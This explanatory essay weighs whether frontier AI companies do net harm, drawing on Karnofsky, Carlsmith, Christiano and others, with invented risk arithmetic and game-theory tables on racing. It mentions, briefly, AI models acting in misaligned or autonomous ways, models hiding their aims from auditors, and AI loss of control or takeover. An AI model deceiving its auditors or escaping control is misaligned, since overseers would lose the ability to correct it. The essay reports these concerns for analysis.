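# Are AI companies bad by default? The case for and against, and how to judge whether a company puts societal risk before commercial success

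## What does it mean to call an AI company bad by default?

A frontier company trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Very few firms can afford to do this. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders, with xAI and Mistral as contenders.

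Most of those companies still matter in late 2026, though their order shifts from week to week. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model ability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, while Meta released a cheap model for repetitive tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) also lists a new model from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, describes a race between two companies, leaving out Google. He puts annual revenue at the current rate at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and values each company at roughly $1.2 trillion.

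The critics worry about societal risk, meaning large-scale harm to people outside the company, up to and including human extinction. Much of the worry starts from alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a system much cleverer than its makers. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, ranked the dangers in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He cares most about a concentration of power in which either AI systems or malicious people become stronger than the rest of the world combined. AI that gives would-be makers of biological weapons the expertise they lack is also high on his list.

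By November 2026, recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor without human help, had also become a leading fear. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who estimates about a one in three chance that, on the present course, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will arrive within a year.

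Anthropic warns investors about some of this in the prospectus it published in October 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the company says that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. Lawyers put every conceivable risk into such lists, and this one runs to about 94 pages, so the warning is weak evidence of what the company expects. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the industry, complains in a close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

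The dispute is unusual because people who cited these dangers founded two of the leading companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people's abilities in every area, benefits all of humanity. In 2021 seven of its staff left to start Anthropic. 80,000 Hours connects their departure with differing views on safety, while Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* refers more generally to disagreements over how to build AI. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) recounts that the new company raised $124 million that May, in a round led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and said it would develop AI systems that people could better understand and control. Since then, OpenAI has fought to loosen its nonprofit's control, and Anthropic has sold shares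 to the public.

The people trying to make AI safe often share an employer with the people making it more powerful. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to the same community and go to the same parties. He observes that AI works that way. OpenAI and DeepMind had two of the biggest safety teams in the field while also doing capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful. A company whose founders say they build a dangerous technology in order to make it less dangerous is harder to classify than an oil company with an environmental department.

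### Three claims in one phrase

Joe Carlsmith wrote about AI risk for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and then took a job at Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) clearly states an objection he does not accept, that "frontier AI companies, by default, are net negative for the world" and that one should not work for them. This objection can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

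One meaning is that frontier companies do net harm, leaving the world at higher risk than it would have been without them. The usual argument is that a company doing capabilities work brings very powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. This is an empirical claim, but it depends on a comparison with a world nobody can observe. It would be weaker if rivals would have moved just as fast without the company, or if the company produced protections that others adopted and would not have invented themselves. 80,000 Hours gives a possible example of such protections. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required protections, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within about a year. The guide says only that Anthropic's example "seems to have influenced" them, and the episode counts in Anthropic's favor only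 to the extent that the frameworks lower the risk. It is also not evidence about companies that set no such example. A single company that did no net harm would disprove the claim that all frontier companies do, but not the claim that most do.

Others hold that taking part is wrong however little difference one participant makes, so it is no defence that somebody else would have done the same work. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for refusing harmful work even when another applicant would step in. Karnofsky says that many people consider his job inherently unethical, and he takes their reasoning seriously. He compares it to the argument against littering. One wrapper makes no difference, but the street would be clean if everyone who wanted it clean didn't litter, so none of them should. He accepts that rule but denies that it fits AI, because he thinks many competitors don't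 want to slow down and wouldn't follow anyone's example. If he is wrong about what they want, his defence against this charge is much weaker.

Another argument leads to the same conclusion, and his answer does not rebut it. Carlsmith writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive. This objection is about consent and authority, so it would hold even if every rival were racing willingly. A public decision to permit the risk would count against it, as would good evidence that the risk is no larger than others that societies already tolerate. For Carlsmith, the second is ruled out because he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He still took the job. He thinks the remedy is to stop any company from holding such a position, and he does not infer that each employee must refuse to work for one in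 the meantime.

Calling an AI company bad "by default" most directly means presuming that a frontier company is harmful until it shows otherwise. This presumption puts the burden of proof on the company but doesn't predict how the evidence will turn out. Anyone who wants to reject the presumption for all frontier companies has to argue about what kind of technology AI is. Karnofsky and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, both favour letting nearly all technologies go ahead and dealing with problems as they appear, but both make an exception for AI. Wiblin makes one other exception, for creating new diseases in order to study them. Someone who thinks AI will fail in small, correctable ways, as most products do, has no reason to make an exception for it, and a long run of powerful systems failing only in those ways would support that view.

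A single company can also rebut the presumption through its conduct, by sending a costly signal, an action that a company indifferent to risk would be unlikely to take because it costs too much. 80,000 Hours advises job-seekers to look at big expenditures and corporate deals before statements. By that test, a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models if stated protections are not in place, is weak evidence until the company loses money by keeping it, at which point it becomes strong evidence. Karnofsky warns against basing trust on any single promise or governance device. He would compare a company's whole record with those of its competitors, and he tells people who cannot do so not to trust any AI company. A defender of Anthropic can therefore accept the presumption, at least as advice for people who cannot make that comparison.

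### Compared with what?

Judging whether a company does harm requires comparing it with an alternative, and people on opposite sides often use different alternatives without saying so. Suppose an imaginary company, Northlight, trains frontier models with more care than most, and the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is 12 per cent (all numbers here are invented). If Northlight had never existed and nobody had taken its place, there would be one fewer company in the race and the chance would be 10 per cent. If a careless competitor had hired its staff and taken its investors' money instead, the chance would be 15 per cent. If Northlight's managers had given up revenue whenever safety required it, the chance would be 8 per cent. Northlight has therefore added two points of risk compared with leaving its place empty, removed three compared with the careless competitor, and fallen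 four points short of what it could have done.

Comparing a company with a careless competitor, or with no company in its place, means guessing what would have happened if it had not acted. Which guess is better depends on whether talent and capital would have gone elsewhere. Karnofsky considers what competitors would do. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects the others would welcome the news and recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects only a slight slowdown. He would like the slowdown for its own sake but thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit. Carlsmith imagines the present field with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the field without it. Critics who want a halt by international agreement compare the company with a world in which nobody builds such systems, so what a careless competitor would do has little bearing on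 their judgment.

Comparing a company with an ideally careful one measures how far it falls short of its duty. Unlike the other comparisons, this one doesn't depend on a prediction that the alternative would have existed. Carlsmith applies a similar standard when he says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has a plan for superintelligence that would satisfy "a prudent and coordinated civilization". He still judges Anthropic good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than he would like. The two judgements are consistent because a company can fall short of its duty and still do more good than harm.

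Whether a company should have been started is also a separate question from whether it should stop now. Anthropic may have raised the risk by entering the race in 2021, and it might raise the risk again by leaving now if its methods and staff passed to somebody worse. In November 2026 some of its employees were asking whether it should stop training better models without waiting for competitors to do the same. Hashim and colleagues quote a *New York Times* account in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejects the idea. He and those employees can disagree about this without settling whether founding the company was a mistake.

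### Who holds which position, and with what interest

Joe Rogero takes one of the strictest positions. When engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier lab, he always says no. In a June 2025 post, he argued that the labs chiefly produce research that hastens superhuman machines, that none is on course to align them, and that most of the labs' safety work serves to excuse further scaling. He writes and edits for the communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to his MIRI staff profile, *Joe Rogero*, and he names MIRI among the places to work instead. He has no shares whose value depends on the answer, but arguing this side is close to his job.

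*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, extends the objection to those who help the labs recruit. It criticises 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, which it says safety advisers should "by default" not support. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a lab job, even one outside safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers.

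80,000 Hours concludes that "it's complicated". It recommends some roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, and advises against most others unless the applicant has strong grounds to trust the company's leaders. It discloses in a footnote that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its guide is nonetheless much less favourable to the companies than he is.

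Karnofsky argues that some ways of reducing the risk require competing at the frontier. A company there can lower the safety tax (the money, time or performance a company gives up to make its systems safer) enough that others adopt the same protections. It can also start a race to the top, in which companies copy or outdo each other's safety practices, and it can tell the world what the newest models do.

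Karnofsky has a very large financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, whom the company's *Form S-1* (2026) lists as president and co-founder. At the time of the interview, Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Mint reports that she holds about 241.4 million shares, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. At that price, her stake would be worth about $20 billion. Karnofsky says that money has never driven his decisions, and that he does not expect anyone to believe him. Carlsmith, whose defence of Anthropic is more hesitant, also accepts shares in it for now and calls the conflict of interest real.

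Another defence is that the risks are overstated. If extinction is not a serious prospect, a frontier company needs no special justification for existing, and one can judge it like any other software company. 80,000 Hours names Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as a prominent sceptic of AI safety. Meta was building frontier models at the time and had not joined its rivals in voicing concern about catastrophe.

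People who doubt the risks are not always friendly to the companies, however. Hashim and colleagues describe the MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026, which accuses Anthropic of using safety as a brand while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories include Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects catastrophe, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long played down such forecasts. They could agree because the statement condemns one company's conduct and does not address whether every frontier company is harmful. Another signatory, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, claims that many safety groups agreed privately but would not sign for fear of losing relationships or future funding. Outsiders cannot check this claim. If he is right, some of Anthropic's critics are staying silent in public, partly to protect funding from people close to the company.

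## Does building frontier AI in order to make it safer raise the risk?

The main argument that frontier companies do net harm is that they bring forward the date when very powerful AI exists. Most people at such a company contribute to this. Researchers and engineers do so directly, while the people who sell products or seek investment raise the money for the next model. Alignment is still unsolved, so the world needs the time before that date to prepare, and a company that shortens that time is mainly producing risk, whatever its founders intended. 80,000 Hours finds a simple argument of this kind "very powerful", though it lists several exceptions.

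How much the lost time matters depends partly on how close anyone is to solving alignment. The bleakest view comes from *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They think no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, and they call even the more cautious companies reckless. If they are right, safety work at those companies cannot make up for the lost time. Extra time would then be useful mainly because governments might halt the work or somebody might find a different method.

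Karnofsky was less pessimistic in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, which he wrote before he joined Anthropic. People often expect alignment to be very hard because AI could quickly outgrow its supervisors. The supervisors would then face the hard version of the problem without aligned systems of roughly human ability to help them. Karnofsky found this plausible but saw no reason to put its probability above 50 per cent.

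A company might also try to manage without a full solution, and Anthropic described such a plan on its alignment blog in April 2025. Researchers would audit a model several times during its development, using many methods at once. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, undo as much of the later training as necessary and try again. They would stop when the model appeared well aligned, or when repeated failures persuaded them to change plans and explain why the problem looked intractable. The plan works only if the audits can catch a model that hides its aims, and if the company would change plans after failing.

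### Did people worried about AI start the race?

Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, says that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He makes the claim in one sentence without evidence, but for OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders' own statements about why they started the companies support it.

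Helping to found a company that joins a race is different from causing the race, which somebody else might have started a little later. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and the discussion below it, he grants that the big argument against people like him is that they helped to train language models at all. Replying to a similar charge, one participant says that ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's models. Alec Radford of OpenAI then introduced the practice of first training such a model on large amounts of text, for reasons unrelated to alignment. This partly clears the alignment researchers, but it does less to clear OpenAI's founders, since Radford worked for the company they had started.

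Schmied thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that AI safety efforts have done more good than harm so far, and says he would change his mind easily. He also quotes Karnofsky, who suspects such work is barely more likely than not to turn out well.

### Safety research that improves the product

Rogero argues that most safety work inside the companies enables or excuses further scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. He says developers can use tests for dangerous abilities as training targets, and research into how a model works internally may also show them how to make it more efficient. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen adds that a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

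The best-known example on both sides is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text is fluent but does not reliably do what a user asks. To improve it, developers ask people to compare several of its answers and choose the better ones. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. Then they adjust the original model, over many rounds, so that its answers score higher with the reward model. People only have to recognise a good answer, so nobody has to write a rule for what makes it good.

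Christiano wanted this method as a first step towards supervising systems whose work is hard for people to judge. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts. He also thought researchers would learn more about how alignment fails by building a simple version than by arguing about it. But a model that follows instructions and rarely embarrasses its maker is also much easier to sell. The method's main weakness is that it rewards answers that look good to people, and, as Christiano says, some things look fine but are bad. That weakness matters less to a salesman than to a safety researcher.

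Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thinks somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Oliver Habryka disagrees in the comments, arguing that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimates that its effect was equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

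Their disagreement is partly about what made ChatGPT a success. Christiano thinks that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. He gives more weight to the easy chat format and to the public not having noticed how far the models had come. He cites comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained on the answers that reviewers had rated highest and the other with a reward model. The one trained with a reward model was only modestly better. Habryka points to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. But it was a guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and another commenter thought the company had simply trained Sydney badly. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, which shows how much the product mattered, but not how much of its success came from the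 training method rather than the free and convenient website.

Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks nearer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought that the new money went more directly into building AGI and that the release might have made the race much worse. These are quick guesses by two informed people in a comment thread, and RLHF can account for only part of either figure.

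Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by improving capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner is a real effect, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is fair, but the harm also came sooner, since RLHF was put to commercial use earlier. He also concedes that he had expected the follow-up research to start working on much smaller models and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, so at least part of the head start was of little use to safety.

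RLHF is therefore evidence that alignment research can speed up AI, but not that the harm was larger than the benefit. Other kinds of safety research may be much less useful commercially. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but admits that people disagree sharply about which research lowers the risk.

Safety research can also raise the risk without speeding up AI development. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than is rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would refuse to launch a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe but would launch it at 10 per cent. A technique that lowers the chance from 30 to 10 per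 cent makes the system safer, but it also leads the company to launch it, which exposes the world to a 10 per cent risk it would not otherwise have faced.

### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, turn this worry into a general argument. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall at some point. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls. Without the chalk she will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

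The same argument about AI has four premises. The first is that AI will at some point fail seriously, meaning that it will directly cause at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. The third is that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. Together these imply that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to reject a premise.

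An optimist who denies that a serious failure is certain has to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues think this is unlikely, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment. It also requires precision, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage even by acting at random. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance would sometimes put danger ahead. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't show that one is certain.

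Others argue that a later failure need not be worse, because we can limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that limiting the damage depends on the same fallible people, and that damage is harder to undo than to cause. But they concede that fixing handles to the cliff might be an excellent idea, because although the climber would get higher, she could also grab them on the way down. Anthropic's plan to detect misalignment and undo the training that produced it is meant to be more like handles than chalk.

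Someone could also accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but deny that this makes the world worse overall. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who is going to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, and then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but is obviously still right. They treat this reply as a challenge to the third premise, that safety measures postpone the first failure. It fits better as a challenge to the second, because someone can accept that the first failure is postponed and still deny that a worse first failure means a worse world.

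The argument looks weakest here. The climber's first fall ends her climb, but a small AI disaster ends AI development only if people decide to stop. If they carry on, leaving out the safety measures adds early disasters without preventing the late one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI which seems safe will attract more funding and so bring the final disaster sooner. This answer turns the climber argument back into the acceleration argument, which depends on how much safety work speeds up AI development.

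### When is a delay worth having?

Some work at a frontier company speeds up the development of powerful AI much more than other work. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models with more computing power and data contributes most. Improving a model after its main training, or building applications with it, contributes less directly. But better products attract investment, which pays for the next round of scaling. RLHF is done after the main training, which is why Christiano and Habryka argued about its effect on investment.

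Slowing down can also lead to faster progress later. If chips keep accumulating while AI research is paused, developers could train much larger systems as soon as they resumed. This effect, called a hardware overhang, would leave less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. Christiano expected it and related effects to cancel most of the benefit of any delay from avoiding RLHF.

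Ellen objects that chips don't accumulate by themselves. AI companies were buying so many that Nvidia could not keep up, and this demand makes chipmakers expand. If the companies slowed down, fewer chips would be made. This is a strong objection to the idea that computing power grows independently of AI research, but existing chips would still be there. A limit on computing power itself avoids much of the problem. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute?* models a project with a tenth of the usual computing power, and suggests that a real cut would probably slow the project somewhat more than the model estimates.

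The value of extra time also depends on how people use it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time different levels of political will might provide for safety work. Strong international cooperation could give ten years, and action by the US government one to three. A leading company acting alone might have a lead of two to nine months to use, and in a worse case a small team inside a company would have only a limited share of its computing power. Losing three months would matter little out of ten years but would take up a third of a nine-month lead, though a careful company that speeds up may be lengthening its lead over less careful rivals.

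The timing of a delay also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats loss of control over AI as a hazard, a chance of catastrophe each month. A chance of about 1 per cent a month comes to about 11 per cent over a year. Some of this danger builds up for as long as people live with a system of a given power. A delay before dangerous systems exist gives people time to prepare, but a delay after companies have deployed them may add to the danger each month unless safety research lowers it quickly enough.

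Some writers doubt that it is always better for powerful AI to arrive later. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if powerful AI arrives at an intermediate date than if it arrives soon, and 55 to 90 per cent more than if it arrives late. An early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. On these estimates, a company does harm if it brings the arrival forward from an intermediate date, but might do good if it brings it forward from a very late one. Estimates of the future's value are even less reliable than estimates of risk.

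The philosopher Bostrom (2026) makes a different case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without it. Counting only existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that the best course is often to move quickly at first and then pause briefly before full deployment. A badly run pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that the risk of catastrophe may be worth taking, which does not rebut the charge that a company raises it. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from a catastrophe.

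### How much safety work would make up for the lost time?

To avoid raising the overall risk, a company's safety work must remove at least as much risk as the company adds by bringing powerful AI nearer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent, that each month of lost preparation adds 0.2 percentage points, and that the company brings powerful AI three months nearer. This adds 0.6 points, so to break even its safety work must remove 0.6 points from the original 20, a cut of 3 per cent. In general, the proportional cut needed is the risk added per month, times the number of months, divided by the baseline risk.

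| Baseline risk | Added per month lost | Months nearer | Risk added | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 points | 3 | 0.6 points | 3% |
| 10% | 0.2 points | 3 | 0.6 points | 6% |
| 75% | 0.2 points | 3 | 0.6 points | 0.8% |
| 20% | 0.05 points | 3 | 0.15 points | 0.75% |
| 20% | 1 point | 3 | 3 points | 15% |
| 20% | 0.2 points | 1 | 0.2 points | 1% |
| 20% | 0.2 points | 12 | 2.4 points | 12% |

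A small proportional cut in a large risk removes many percentage points, but this doesn't mean the company has an easier task when the danger is greater. Where alignment is very hard, each lost month probably adds more risk and safety work probably achieves less. If each lost month adds 1 per cent of the baseline risk, offsetting three lost months takes a 3 per cent cut, however large the baseline is.

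The calculation also assumes that the company's safety work lowers the risk from everyone's AI. If the work helps only with the company's own models, and those account for a third of the risk, the company has to make them 9 per cent safer to break even. Publishing safety research, or persuading competitors to use it, therefore makes a large difference to the result.

People have estimated some of these inputs. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, by a safety researcher, puts the chance of AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of losing control is 75 per cent if AI development goes ahead at full speed. The estimates for ChatGPT give an idea of scale for the months lost. With the other invented numbers unchanged, Christiano's one to four weeks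 would require a cut of 0.2 to 0.9 per cent, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks a cut of 1.8 to 3.7 per cent. Those figures are for a single product, and a whole company may have a much larger effect over several years.

Any estimate of how much harm a lost month of safety research does, or how much a company's safety work achieves, is a guess. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* says that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. It cites Amodei's argument that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. This would help a company at the frontier, which can use the best models for safety work, but it would also mean that each month of research the world loses does more harm.

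Commenters on Rogero's post had a similar argument with different numbers. One wrote that if the companies have even a 20 per cent chance of building an aligned superintelligence, a single employee who raised it to 20.01 per cent would have achieved something incredible. Another asked what harm the same work might do by speeding up AI. If nonprofit researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem given enough time, lowering that chance by 0.0025 percentage points would cancel the employee's contribution.

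The reply gives no derivation for that threshold, but it follows if either group's success would be enough and the two outcomes are independent. The company's success makes a difference only in the 20 per cent of cases where the nonprofits fail, so raising its chance by 0.01 points raises the overall chance by 0.002 points. The nonprofits' success makes a difference in the 80 per cent of cases where the company fails, so lowering their chance by 0.0025 points lowers the overall chance by the same 0.002. If the nonprofits' chance were only 20 per cent, the employee could lower it by 0.01 points, four times as much, before doing net harm.

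Neither commenter claimed to have measured any of this, and the first objected that the argument relied on a very controversial assumption, that companies will fail at alignment while nonprofits can succeed. They eventually agreed on the source of their disagreement. The first expects alignment to come from work much like ordinary AI development, so the companies seem to be trying. The second thinks the companies are mostly pretending, and says he bases this on how corporations behave, which he knows more about than the technology.

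## If a careful company stopped, would the others slow down?

How much time the world loses because of a company depends on what its rivals would do without it. If they race mainly because it does, the world loses far more time than the company's own research would take away. If they would race anyway, stopping would gain the world very little time. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps to separate these cases. In the tables below, a careful company and one rival can each race or slow down, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The careful company's rank comes first.

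### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would most like to race while the other slows down, but both prefer slowing together to racing together.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Careful company races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by both slowing down. If only the careful company stops, the rival keeps going and gets its favourite outcome. A bare promise to slow down together won't hold, because each side gains by breaking it. An agreement with inspections and penalties would leave both better off, and is possible if somebody can enforce it. Companies that expect to compete for years might also maintain a slowdown by threatening to race again if the other cheats, but only if they could detect cheating and respond before anyone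 won outright.

In an assurance game, both companies like slowing together best of all, and each races only because it fears the other will.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Careful company races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each company's best choice is to do whatever the other does. If the careful company stops and the rival can verify it, the rival stops too. An agreement needs no penalties, but each company must be able to check on the other.

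How sure a company must be that its rival will slow depends on how bad it would be to be left behind. The rankings give only an order, but if we treat the numbers as measures of value, a company that slows gains one point if its rival also slows (4 instead of 3) and loses one if the rival races (1 instead of 2). It should therefore slow if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so. But if being left behind were a disaster worth −7 instead of 1, the company would risk losing nine points to gain one, and would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that the rival would slow.

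Finally, the rival may be determined to race. Suppose the careful company has the same preferences as in the assurance game, but the rival would rather both companies race than both slow down.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company slows | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Careful company races | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

The rival races whatever the careful company does, and would be very glad to see it stop. It would also refuse an enforceable agreement to slow down, because it would rather both companies raced than both slowed. Somebody would have to pay it to slow down or force it to, for instance by law or by limiting its supply of chips.

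The tables leave out the careful company's own contribution to progress. When it stops, the field slows a little even if no rival reacts, unless its researchers go to work for the rivals.

### Karnofsky's argument that this is not a coordination failure

Karnofsky claims that many competitors do not want to slow down. Some of them, he told 80,000 Hours in July 2025, don't believe in the risks, and a few may not care about them. He imagines someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 10 per cent chance of owning the most successful business of all time, and considers that a great deal. If people like Karnofsky left, the others would take the investment and much of the talent. He therefore expects that progress would slow only slightly, mostly because those who left would no longer be working on capabilities.

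Karnofsky also rejects another argument for leaving. On some theories of rational choice, people should choose as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. That might favour leaving if the heads of the other companies thought like him, but he sees little or no correlation between his decisions and theirs. He compares the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers that are trying to kill you, where trying to kill them doesn't count as defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

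The comparison assumes that the careful company doesn't affect how its rivals behave. But the company may well affect their pace, since a strong new model from one company gives the others a reason to hurry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but believes that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall.

Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that the prisoner's dilemma may once have been a fair description. In 2019 the main companies were OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic joined them in 2021, and the leaders of all three were fairly anxious about AGI. If one had slowed, the others might have followed. Since then some of those companies have changed and many less worried competitors have arrived.

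Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a company thinks that if it slows down, each rival has an 80 per cent chance of doing the same, and that a single holdout would spoil the effort. With one rival, the chance that everyone slows down is 80 per cent. With four rivals who decide independently, it is only 41 per cent. A company that needed better than even odds would then race, even though each rival is as trustworthy as before.

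Karnofsky agreed that Wiblin was "directionally" right. He thinks a withdrawal by people like him ten years earlier would have slowed the field more, though still only moderately, and would have been less valuable because nobody was doing much with the extra time. Amodei (2026) makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* about the 2023 calls for a pause, when he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. If both are right, slowing down together was easiest when it was least useful. But people could also have used the extra time to work on laws and inspection methods, which take years to develop and which the companies now say they need.

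Wiblin also suggested that leaders who sound unconcerned might privately be worried and glad to slow down if everyone did, but say otherwise for strategic reasons. Karnofsky answered that he knows a fair amount about what the big players say in different settings, and that this is not his impression. He suspects that some people who privately tell safety researchers they wish they could slow down do not mean it. He said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that everyone was secretly thinking this way, and astonished if it were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China.

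He still sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level unless government policy binds everyone to the same requirements. This is consistent with his view of the race, since compulsion is one of the few things that can restrain a rival determined to race.

### How close the rivals are

According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's November essay, he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right and the leading company stopped, a competitor would usually catch up within a few months.

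One company can therefore gain very little time by slowing down alone. Doing so is also riskier for a company whose rivals are close behind, so it needs more confidence in them before it slows.

But a close race doesn't show why the companies are racing. Both may love winning, or each may be afraid of the other, and only frightened companies would welcome a way out of the race. The gaps between released models can also mislead, because companies release at different times and keep some models back. It also matters how many companies are in contention. Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between those two would achieve a great deal. But two months later, Anthropic had to overtake a Google model to take first place on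 an independent index, so leaving Google out would be risky.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

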